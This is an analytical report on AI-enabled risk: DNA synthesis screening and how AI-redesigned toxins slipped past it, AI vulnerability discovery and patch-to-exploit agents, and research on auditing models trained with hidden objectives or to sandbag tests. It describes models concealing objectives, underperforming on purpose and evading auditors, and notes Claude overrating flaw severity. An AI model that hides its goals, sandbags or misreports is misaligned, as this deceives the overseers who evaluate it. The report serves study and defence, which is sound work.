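Outsiders have only partly checked these judgments. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees, on the public evidence, that the model probably hasn't reached CB-2. But the reviewers object that the conclusion relies heavily on perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom commented on chemical weapons. They also found no sign that Anthropic let outsiders assess this model's chemical and biological abilities before release, although it did for other risks.

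SecureBio, the nonprofit whose tests OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and called this the first review of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Companies that set their own thresholds can also change them, as Anthropic did for novel weapons in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

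The same report disclosed that an internal setting had switched off the biological weapons filters for eleven months on platforms where about 50,000 outside contractors rated the models' answers, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. The gap covered about 133 million exchanges. Another Anthropic model searched them and flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests.

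Staff read the 62 and a sample of the tests and found no clearly concerning misuse, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That is reassuring only if the model that did the search missed nothing important. Anthropic also acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. It raised its overall estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to low but not negligible (translated from Clubic's French).

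In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of possible biological misuse, all involving working scientists rather than beginners, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The scientists had hidden the purpose of their research, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether they intended harm. One case showed signs of being work for a military research body. Over 30 days the company found about 35 research efforts that worried it. Anthropic reported that none of the five cases involved its most capable models.

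Press coverage of these cases also quoted Anthropic's line that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." The company wrote this about computer break-ins, and its biological cases don't support the same claim.

### How DNA screening works, and how AI got past it

Cells build proteins by following instructions in DNA, so someone who has designed a new protein usually orders DNA that encodes it. Suppliers make the DNA from a text file the customer sends. Many first compare the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. This check applies whichever AI model the customer used, including an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Filtering hazardous biology out of training data, by contrast, affects only models trained on the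 filtered data.

Comparing sequences with known threats works less well if somebody can change a sequence and keep its function. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, tried this with his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the protein designer David Baker while preparing for a workshop on AI safety. They used AI to rewrite a known toxin and sent the variants to four DNA companies. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reported that virtually all the variants passed the companies' screening. A biosecurity official from the National Security Council read their paper at the workshop and told them they probably shouldn't distribute it.

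The researchers spent much of the next two years working with DNA companies on a fix. Wittmann, Horvitz and ten colleagues published the full study in *Science* in October 2025. They had used open-source design software to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and run them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) reports that thousands got through. The team then developed and deployed patches, and the updated systems caught, on average, about 97 percent of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

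The figures before and after the patch don't measure quite the same thing. The thousands of misses come from the whole collection, including harmless variants that screening doesn't need to catch, while the 97 percent covers only the variants that Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* describes as "more likely to retain wild type–like function", that is, to act like the natural protein.

That likelihood was itself a computer prediction. The team never made the dangerous variants in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many of those that passed screening would have caused harm. The study revealed a gap in screening, but a person who exploited it would still have had to do all the laboratory work.

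Open design tools created this problem, and they also let well-meaning researchers find it and test the repair. As far as anyone has reported, the researchers found it before any attacker did. But anyone could have downloaded the same software during the two years the researchers worked quietly, and an attacker who had used it would have had little reason to say so. The repair was possible because the flaw was in software that a few companies could fix for all their customers. It would not have helped people already exposed to one of the proteins.

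New proteins pose a harder problem for screening. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that screening looks for known proteins of concern, whereas future tools may produce dangerous ones that nobody has seen before. Someone could design such a protein by accident, so the gap creates a risk from reckless users as well as malicious ones.

### Ways around the checkpoint

Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) write in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* that private companies in the United States began developing safeguards after scientists built a virus from chemicals in 2002. These safeguards have been largely voluntary ever since. Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a company that skips the checks may win the order. Gammack also warns that AI could help a customer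 divide a dangerous design into parts that look harmless separately.

Screening is close to a weakest-link defense, because a buyer needs only one supplier to fill a dangerous order. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. More than 80 percent of providers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that 80 percent of suppliers screen and nine in ten of those catch a dangerous order. A buyer who picks a supplier at random would then be stopped 72 percent of the time. If he tried five suppliers, and each decided independently and told no one, he would have an 81 percent chance of getting through at least once.

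Reporting therefore matters as much as refusal, because a supplier that reports the first attempt may prevent the other four. Monrad and colleagues also want policies to leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers are lax, so that he can't go straight to one of them.

Laboratories can avoid DNA suppliers by using a *benchtop synthesizer*, a machine that makes DNA on the spot. James Diggans, one of Wittmann's co-authors, said in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that a 2023 US executive order encouraged the machines' makers to screen their customers, and that the aim was to have several layers of control. Foreign suppliers are another gap. China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, so under American rules alone, customers can still order from many suppliers abroad.

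American rules have recently become stricter, but only for some buyers. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy called NSTM-6, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers.
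- Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test screening systems and suppliers with simulated attacks.
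- Violators can lose their funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years.

The policy doesn't cover individuals who buy DNA with their own money, as a single developer outside a university probably would. A supplier that serves both customers the policy covers and customers it doesn't may decide to screen everybody, but it doesn't have to. A later president can also revise the policy.

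Congress could close the gap by passing the bill described in Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, which would require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. Support for such a law is unusually broad. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favor alongside leaders of DNA companies, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies give up little by signing, since DNA suppliers mainly pay for the screening.

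Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She argues that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

A rule is also easier to write than to apply to AI designs. In October 2026, a federal standard was about to switch from screening sequences by what they resemble to screening them by what they do. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared.

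Customer checks, like other screening for bad intent, also miss recklessness. A careless scientist at a respected institute can pass them because he or she has a good reason for the order and a real address.

### The people who have tried

Few individuals or small groups are known to have attempted a biological attack, and most of them failed or did limited damage. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill, but nobody died. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and several years to work on biological weapons, but failed to cause mass casualties with them. It used a chemical weapon in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. The same year, an Ohio man ordered dangerous bacteria by mail on false letterhead, and the supplier shipped them. He hurt nobody, and Congress then tightened the rules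 on who could receive such organisms.

In the deadliest recent case, letters containing bacteria killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory had sent them by himself, but he died before he could be tried. A later review by independent scientists found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't prove where the bacteria came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had decades of training and authorized access to the bacteria, so he didn't need AI and DNA screening wouldn't have stopped him.

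This record suggests that a lack of skill and access has held attackers back more than a lack of ideas. It is weaker evidence about the future, because all these people worked without AI, and a chatbot can supply some of the expertise they lacked. It also covers very few attacks, all with limited casualties and none causing an epidemic, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a much worse attack is.

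The number of people who try may matter more than how much AI helps each of them. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that two people make a serious attempt in a decade and each has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 4 percent. If AI multiplied each person's chance by 1.42, Hong's estimate for a single task, the total would rise to about 6 percent, or to 10 percent at the top of Hong's range. But if AI also led ten times as many people to try, the total would be about 44 percent even with the 1.42 multiplier.

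The trial in Cambridge couldn't measure that second effect, because the researchers chose who took part. An AI model could encourage people to try by making the work look easier than it is, even if its help is poor. Many of them would fail, and a beginner who trusted a wrong answer might order something suspicious. That order would expose him only if his supplier checked and reported it, which no federal rule yet requires when the customer pays with his own money.

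## Do AI tools fix software flaws before attackers use them?

After someone finds a flaw in a program, people still have to confirm it, write and release a fix, and install the fix on every machine that runs the program. Attackers can exploit the flaw on any machine that doesn't yet have the fix. AI has made finding flaws much faster and writing fixes somewhat faster. Installation is the slowest step, and it was getting slower even before the recent surge in flaws found by AI.

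### Finding flaws

In August 2025 the US defense research agency DARPA finished the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the finalists' code and records, calls it the largest competition of its kind. Systems from seven teams searched 54 million lines of real open-source code in which the organizers had planted flaws.

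The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent), according to the corrected version of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). CyberScoop had earlier reported that they found 77 percent and repaired 61 percent, but those figures assumed 70 planted flaws, a count the organizers later corrected.

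These results combine all seven finalists, so a flaw counts as found if any one system found it. A company that ran only one of the systems would probably find fewer. The systems repaired 68 percent of all 63 flaws and 80 percent of the 54 they found, though DARPA mistakenly describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws found.

The systems cost about $152 per task and took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Twelve were in Java programs, and the systems repaired 11 of those. The other six were in C, an older language used for much of the internet's basic software, and the systems repaired none. The numbers are small, but they suggest that planted flaws may be easier to repair than natural ones, at least in C.

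The teams agreed to publish their systems for anyone to use, so an attacker can download them, but only the part that finds flaws would be much use to him.

The search for software flaws got much faster in 2026. In April Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which selected organizations searched their own software for flaws with an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. After one month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Many of the flaws that Mythos found had gone undiscovered for 10 to 15 years, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast*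 (2026).

Outsiders can't check the figure of 10,000 because Anthropic withholds the details of unrepaired flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to do this, but outsiders must then take the company's word for its own product. Schneier (2026) complained about this in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* and denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

Microsoft issued about 100 security fixes a month in 2025. It issued more than 1,400 in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), which credits AI tools with much of the increase.

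### Confirming them

Anthropic has published more about a separate search, its own scan of open-source projects. Volunteers called maintainers look after many of these projects in their spare time. By May 2026, Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 as serious. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real, but that only 1,094 (62.4 percent) were serious.

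Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count on a public dashboard. It includes flaws of every severity found by any Claude model:

| Step | Count on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside firm's review (included above) | 3,225 |
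| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired by the projects | 629 |

More than 30,000 possible flaws had not gone through outside review by people. Anthropic says the speed of the whole program depends on how many flaws these reviewers can handle.

The 94.2 percent also overstates the share of findings that told a maintainer something new and important. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a "true positive" can be a duplicate, or a real bug that the maintainer does not plan to fix. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries among the 7,349 in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The ledger and the reviewed set overlap only partly, so his counts cannot simply be subtracted from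 the true positives.

Claude also exaggerates how serious the flaws are. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

The best account from the receiving end comes from the lead developer of curl, a tool for transferring data that a great deal of internet software relies on. Early one morning in November 2026, as Daniel Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, his project received an automated email from Anthropic that disclosed 45 security vulnerabilities at once. The project had signed up for the scans. Its maintainers worked through all 45 and reached these verdicts:

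- 5 were security flaws, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 weren't bugs at all.
- 1 was completely wrong, and the change it recommended would have introduced the very flaw it warned about.

Of the 45 reports on curl, 41 (91 percent) pointed to something worth fixing, but only 11 percent correctly identified a security flaw. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. He added that curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as one. Curl is also among the most closely examined programs, so the same scan might well find worse flaws in other programs.

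Sorting reports takes time that maintainers could spend on repairs. The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports during July 2026, which Stenberg (2026) called the "curl summer of bliss". CIS's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of curl's reporting program, and of one run by the company HackerOne, to backlogs of reports.

An attacker with the same 45 findings has an easier job than the maintainer, who has to assess every one. The attacker can discard any finding that doesn't quickly get him into a computer, and nobody is harmed if he discards a real flaw by mistake. Anthropic's reports helped the maintainer by including small programs that trigger the reported faults. But these programs can show only that a bug exists, and somebody still has to judge whether an attacker could use it.

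### Writing the repair

By May maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or 14 percent. By November they had repaired 629 of 5,087 flaws of all kinds, or 12 percent. On both dates about seven in eight reported flaws were still open. The lower rate in November doesn't show that repair is slowing down, because the two figures cover different flaws and many of the later reports were only weeks old.

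One critic, Garrity, put the share far lower, at 0.57 percent, because he found only 217 entries marked as fixed in the ledger and divided by all 37,966 candidates. That denominator is unfair, since people can't repair flaws that haven't been reported to them. He also argued that repairs had stalled, with only 15 more entries marked as fixed since September. But over roughly the same period, the total on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629. The ledger and the dashboard both come from Anthropic, and because their figures don't match, outsiders can't tell how quickly repairs are being made.

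Serious flaws found by Mythos take two weeks to fix on average, according to Anthropic, and some maintainers have asked the company to slow down. AI can draft fixes as well as reports, but Stenberg found that the draft fixes were only sometimes close to what curl needed. More often, a person had to read an overlong report and write the fix. When he published his account, 11 of the 41 genuine problems had not yet been fixed.

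Organizations that own their code and pay people to maintain it fix flaws much faster. Mozilla fixed all 271 of its flaws. Anthropic's business customers used another of the company's tools, with a model already on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A shortage of maintainers therefore seems to slow repairs in open-source projects more than any weakness in the AI does.

If only Anthropic knows about a flaw, whether the delay matters depends on how often somebody else finds the same one. Before AI tools arrived, researchers disagreed about how often that happens. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, now report "a number of cases" in which an AI tool found a flaw and a different researcher then discovered it independently. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that somebody had repaired before Anthropic reported them. Stenberg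 assumed that if he hadn't asked for the scan, other people with similar tools would have found the same problems.

This evidence is anecdotal but consistent. Frequent rediscovery helps defenders only if they repair flaws promptly, because the next person to find a flaw in a long backlog may be an attacker. For this reason, OpenSSH's developers started to release repairs more often instead of saving them up. Curl's developers released their October version a few weeks early to repair one significant flaw, and included repairs for 21 lesser ones, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

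Some attackers still exploit flaws before anyone fixes them. A suspected Chinese espionage group exploited one in VMware's vCenter, which companies use to manage their servers, for more than two months before the manufacturer released a fix, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

### What a repair gives away

Releasing a repair also helps attackers find the flaw. Anyone can compare the new version of a program with the old one, and the changed lines usually show where the flaw was. Security researchers call a flaw an *n-day* when its maker has released a repair, but it stays open on every machine whose owner hasn't installed that repair. Working on an n-day is easier for an AI than looking for an unknown flaw, because the AI only has to read the changes and the maker's notes.

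On 17 November 2026 Google described an AI system, which it calls exploit_agent, that turns security fixes into attacks without human direction. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, the system ran around the clock on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. It compared popular website software before and after each security fix, worked out what the fix had repaired, wrote an attack, and launched it at sites still running the old version. The same server held data stolen from victims. Google's researchers said they had never before seen attackers use AI for the whole sequence without human involvement.

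In an August campaign, attackers used language models against hundreds of organizations that ran the print management software PaperCut. The models tested known flaws and drew up lists of targets, according to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*.

The best-known statistic, the mean time to exploit, doesn't show how long a defender has after a repair comes out. Google's investigators calculate it by averaging the number of days from the release of a repair to the first attack. It was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The mean can be negative because it includes flaws that attackers used before any repair existed. If attackers exploit four flaws ten days after the repair and a fifth 75 days before it, the mean is −7 days, even though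 the administrator had ten days to act in four of the five cases.

AI probably didn't cause most of that fall either. The mean was already below zero in 2024, before capable coding agents were common. *M-Trends 2026*, from Google's incident-response company Mandiant, reports that most successful break-ins in 2025 still came from basic human and organizational failures (Kutscher, 2026). The November discovery is better evidence of what AI is changing now, though it concerns one system whose success rate nobody has reported.

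If developers kept repairs secret, users couldn't install them and would stay exposed to anyone who found the flaw independently. Publishing a repair helps people who install it quickly but puts those who don't at some added risk.

### Installing it

Most organizations don't install fixes quickly. Verizon, the telecommunications company, studies this every year, and its 2026 report covers more than 13,000 organizations. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public catalog of flaws that attackers are known to use. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organizations had fully fixed only 26 percent of these flaws, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and that the median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

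The data predate the surge in AI-assisted searching for flaws, so they don't show its effect. Even before the surge, the typical organization faced about 50 percent more of these urgent flaws than the year before. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) wrote that defenders were working harder than ever and still falling behind. Abbasi's company supplied the repair data and sells tools for managing repairs.

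If an organization takes those 43 days to install a repair, and an attacker needs 20 days to turn the published repair into an attack, the organization is exposed for 23 days. If an AI cuts the attacker's time to one day, the exposure grows to 42 days. Finding the flaw a month sooner wouldn't shorten the exposure, because both periods start when the repair comes out.

Administrators have good reasons to delay installing updates. After Microsoft's April 2026 updates, some of the Windows servers that control logins for an entire organization could get stuck restarting. Administrators who have dealt with that will want to test the next update before installing it everywhere, and they have more to test when the monthly batches of updates are larger.

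Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install repairs written by AI agents before its engineers have finished reviewing them. Whether that is sensible depends on the customer. Suppose waiting ten days for the review carries a 1 percent chance of a $500,000 break-in, an expected loss of $5,000. If the unreviewed repair has a 2 percent chance of causing a $10,000 outage, the expected loss from installing it is $200. If the other figures are the same for a hospital but an outage would cost it $1 million, its expected loss from installing the repair is $20,000, so it should wait for the review.

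Defenders don't need to install every fix equally fast. Of the roughly 95,000 flaws added to the public vulnerability catalog in 2026, only about 200, or one in 500, had appeared on CISA's list of exploited flaws by November. Only one of Microsoft's nearly 1,100 November fixes was for a flaw that attackers were reportedly using. Garrity said in an interview for Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws hadn't grown in the first half of the year, although the number of published flaws had risen sharply.

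This is the strongest evidence against the idea that AI has already given attackers the advantage, but it covers only attacks that somebody noticed, and Garrity's figures end before the PaperCut campaign and exploit_agent. Attackers may also have used few flaws because writing each attack took skill and time, and AI is now reducing the need for both. An organization that repairs only the flaws on the list relies on others being attacked first. When attackers began exploiting a login flaw in some versions of OpenSSH in November, CISA gave federal agencies three days to install the fix, far less than the 43 days Verizon found typical.

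### Who gets left behind

A company that runs its software on its own servers can fix a flaw without waiting for users to install an update. When Cloudflare repairs its network, for example, its customers don't have to do anything. Browsers and phones that update themselves come close to this. Catching a flaw before the code is released is better still, because no user ever has the flaw and attackers have no public fix to study.

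Organizations with old equipment and few technical staff gain the least from AI tools that find and fix flaws. Some of them have equipment that will never be fixed. In November 2026, SonicWall urged customers still using one older generation of its firewalls to replace them immediately. Some connected devices run for 20 years, and their owners may have forgotten that they exist. Using AI to find another flaw in such a device helps only attackers, unless the discovery leads the owner to disconnect it.

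Many small organizations have been safe mainly because nobody bothered to attack them. If a break-in at a small clinic earns a criminal $300 on average but takes $1,000 worth of his time, he will leave the clinic alone however bad its security is. If an AI agent does the work for $50, the attack becomes profitable. The dental clinic in bandcampro's botnet shows that lone attackers already find such places useful.

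These organizations would benefit most from protections that don't depend on installing each patch in time. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed records of network activity. None of this advice is new, and a clinic without a security specialist may need a supplier to implement all of it.

### Removing a flaw for good

Finding and fixing flaws never ends, because programmers keep writing new code and a search can always miss something. *Verification* can rule out a whole class of flaws at once by proving mathematically that a program meets its *specification*, an exact statement of what the program must do.

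Take a bank program that handles withdrawals. The account holds a balance *b*, the customer asks for an amount *a*, and the program works out the new balance *b′*:

If *a* ≤ *b*, then *b′* = *b* − *a*. Otherwise *b′* = *b*.

Suppose the specification requires only that *b′* be zero or more whenever *b* is. The proof has two cases. If *a* ≤ *b*, the new balance, *b* − *a*, can't be negative. If *a* > *b*, the balance stays the same, and it wasn't negative before. The proof covers every possible pair of whole numbers, which testing could never do. Even if the computer stores each number in 32 bits, there are about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

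The program still has a serious flaw. A customer who asks to withdraw −50 passes the check, because −50 is less than the balance *b*, and ends up with *b* + 50. The proof is correct, but nobody required it to show that a withdrawal can't increase the balance.

The bank can strengthen the specification to say that *b′* must be at least zero and at most *b*. The proof then fails for negative amounts, which shows the programmer where the flaw is. Changing the program's test to 0 ≤ *a* ≤ *b* fixes it. But a program that ignores every request would also satisfy this specification, so the bank needs to add that *b′* = *b* − *a* whenever 0 ≤ *a* ≤ *b*.

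Even then, the proof guarantees only that this piece of code meets its specification, assuming the hardware and compiler work correctly. It doesn't stop an attacker from logging in with a stolen password.

Writing proofs by hand is slow, expert work. The best-known verified program, an operating system core called seL4, has fewer than 10,000 lines of C, and its proof took a team of specialists years. DARPA's contest covered more than 5,000 times as much code.

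AI models are better suited to proving properties of software than to reporting bugs, because a simple program can check a proof automatically. Bad proofs therefore waste only computing time, whereas a maintainer can spend a morning on a bad bug report. If a model proves a given property in one out of ten independent attempts, it has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. Some proofs will be beyond a model however often it tries, and a person has to check that the model hasn't weakened the specification to make the proof easier.

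*Memory-safe* programming languages such as Rust offer a cheaper but partial guarantee by blocking a common class of errors in how a program uses the computer's memory. In 2026 somebody used AI agents to rewrite curl in Rust, turning 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in about three weeks, at a claimed cost of $8,600. Stenberg, who opposes rewrites, calculated that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 (17 percent) of the 81 security flaws confirmed in curl so far that year. While the agents worked, his project fixed about 200 more bugs, and the rewrite didn't include those fixes.

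He thought the rewrite was possible because curl has excellent documentation and thousands of tests, which together amount to a specification. Most existing programs have nothing like that, and the people who knew what the code was meant to do may have left. A model could write a specification from the code, but it would have to guess which behavior was intended. Given the first version of the withdrawal program, it might specify that customers should be able to withdraw −50.

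## Can auditing tools catch a harmful AI system or the person building it?

Auditors can't prove that a chatbot behaves as it should in the way a mathematician can prove that a program meets its specification, because nobody has written a specification for everything a chatbot should and shouldn't do. They have to search for harmful behavior, which may appear only in answers to certain questions. A developer's requests to an AI provider, or traces left in a victim's network, may reveal who built a harmful system even if no auditor ever sees it.

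### A model with a secret

Samuel Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked other researchers to find it. Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers, and reward models have biases that a chatbot can exploit. Marks's team trained the language model on invented documents about such biases, then on examples of answers that exploited some of them. It learned to write whatever it expected a reward model to score highly, even when this made the answer worse. The team then trained it not to reveal this objective.

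*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes how four teams investigated a model trained to hide an objective. The teams knew nothing about the training, and three of them found the objective. The successful teams searched the training data, examined the model's internal activity, and used prompts that got around its training to hide the objective. One method was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because it had learned to hide the objective only when writing as the assistant.

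The fourth team could send the model messages but had neither its weights nor its training data, and didn't find the hidden objective. This single failure doesn't show which of the two the team needed. The game also couldn't produce a false alarm, because the only model in it did have a hidden objective.

### AI auditors

Researchers can measure how often AI agents solve this game because agents can start afresh each time, whereas people know the answer after playing once. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved Marks's game in 13 percent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. Anthropic had used the game while developing the agents, so the agents may do worse on unfamiliar models. Another agent held hundreds of conversations with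 test models and uncovered seven of the ten behaviors that researchers had planted in them, but a person had to read the many transcripts it flagged.

In AuditBench, a larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations or subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. The second behavior resembles the secret loyalty that an insider at a laboratory might plant. An auditing agent that could only chat with the models identified the hidden behavior 35.5 percent of the time. Its success rate rose to 58 percent with the best additional tool, which used a helper model to write many openings for the audited model to continue.

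Those averages combine models that varied widely in difficulty. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest group and 22.2 percent on the hardest, where the researchers had trained the models more effectively to conceal their behavior. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chatting by more than about two percentage points. A malicious developer would presumably choose the training that conceals best, so 22 percent is a better estimate of the agent's success against him than 58 percent. The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger model might do better.

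An audit also counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. A list of ten guesses with one right is useful to a developer who can check them all, but it is poor grounds for accusing anyone.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted known behaviors in hundreds of copies of one base model, then trained a small add-on that makes each copy describe what it has learned. Auditors can attach the same add-on to other models fine-tuned from that base. It raised the auditing agent's success rate on AuditBench to 59 percent. Shenoy and colleagues give 53 percent for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58 percent for theirs, so the improvement may be as small as one point.

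The add-on did less well on an open copy of Marks's model, which had 52 planted habits. The copy's self-reports mentioned only two of these habits without the add-on and 16 with it. They never mentioned the objective that tied the habits together, so an auditor would not have learned why the model behaved oddly.

### False alarms

Every model in AuditBench hides something, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag an innocent one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models. *Sandbagging* means doing badly on a test to conceal an ability, and a developer might train a dangerous model to do this to get it past evaluators. One team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, trained five models, two that sandbagged and three harmless ones with distracting quirks.

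After 160 person-hours, the auditing team had classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers. Coin tosses would have classified 2.5 correctly on average. The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. One auditing team and five models are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the results show how badly an audit can go when somebody is trying to fool the auditors.

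More encouragingly, training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance every time. The training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But an evaluator who only needs to know how capable a model is can apply this training before testing it, without determining whether it was sandbagging.

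Shenoy's add-on later gave a weak signal on the same two sandbaggers. These models reported some form of sandbagging in 33 percent of their answers, compared with 15.8 percent for models that had other hidden behaviors but didn't sandbag. If one model in ten were a sandbagger, a single such answer would raise the probability that a model was sandbagging from 10 percent to only about 19 percent.

The best measurement of false alarms comes from hosted fine-tuning, where a customer uploads training examples and the provider trains the model on its own computers. Some harmful sets of examples get past content filters because each example looks innocent by itself. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an AI agent inspect fine-tuning jobs and score their risk from 0 to 10. The agent audited eight harmful jobs and five harmless ones,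 20 times each with every set of tools it was given. The table shows how much the results depend on what the agent can examine.

| What the agent could use | Share of harmful audits caught, at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The customer's training data | 23.1% |
| All the tools | 56.2% |

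Suppose a provider handles 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and 20 are malicious. At these rates, the agent would flag about 11 of the malicious jobs and 100 honest ones. That is too many mistakes for the provider to close accounts automatically, but human reviewers could check 111 jobs far more easily than 10,000.

The 56.2 percent detection rate is fragile, though. It falls to 4.2 percent without the tool for running code. If the provider accepts 5 percent false alarms instead of 1 percent, the two setups are almost equal, at 60.1 and 59.5 percent. Each setup had only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so one or two unusually high scores can greatly change the detection rate at 1 percent false alarms.

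### Who has to submit to an audit?

A provider of hosted fine-tuning has the training data and the model from before and after fine-tuning, because the customer's work runs on its machines. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model on his own computer keeps the data and the fine-tuned model to himself, and usually nobody can make him show them, however good auditing tools become.

Auditing tools can still help a reckless developer. Sheshadri, Egler and Shenoy and their colleagues all published their tools, so a developer who worries that narrow training has made his model behave badly on other tasks can run them before release. He will do so only if he cares enough or someone requires it. A malicious developer can use the same tools to check whether his model would pass an audit.

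Other people could make an audit a condition of something the developer wants from them:

| Who could require an audit | What they could examine | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A model-sharing site | The uploaded weights, and often the open model he started from | Models he shares privately or never shares |
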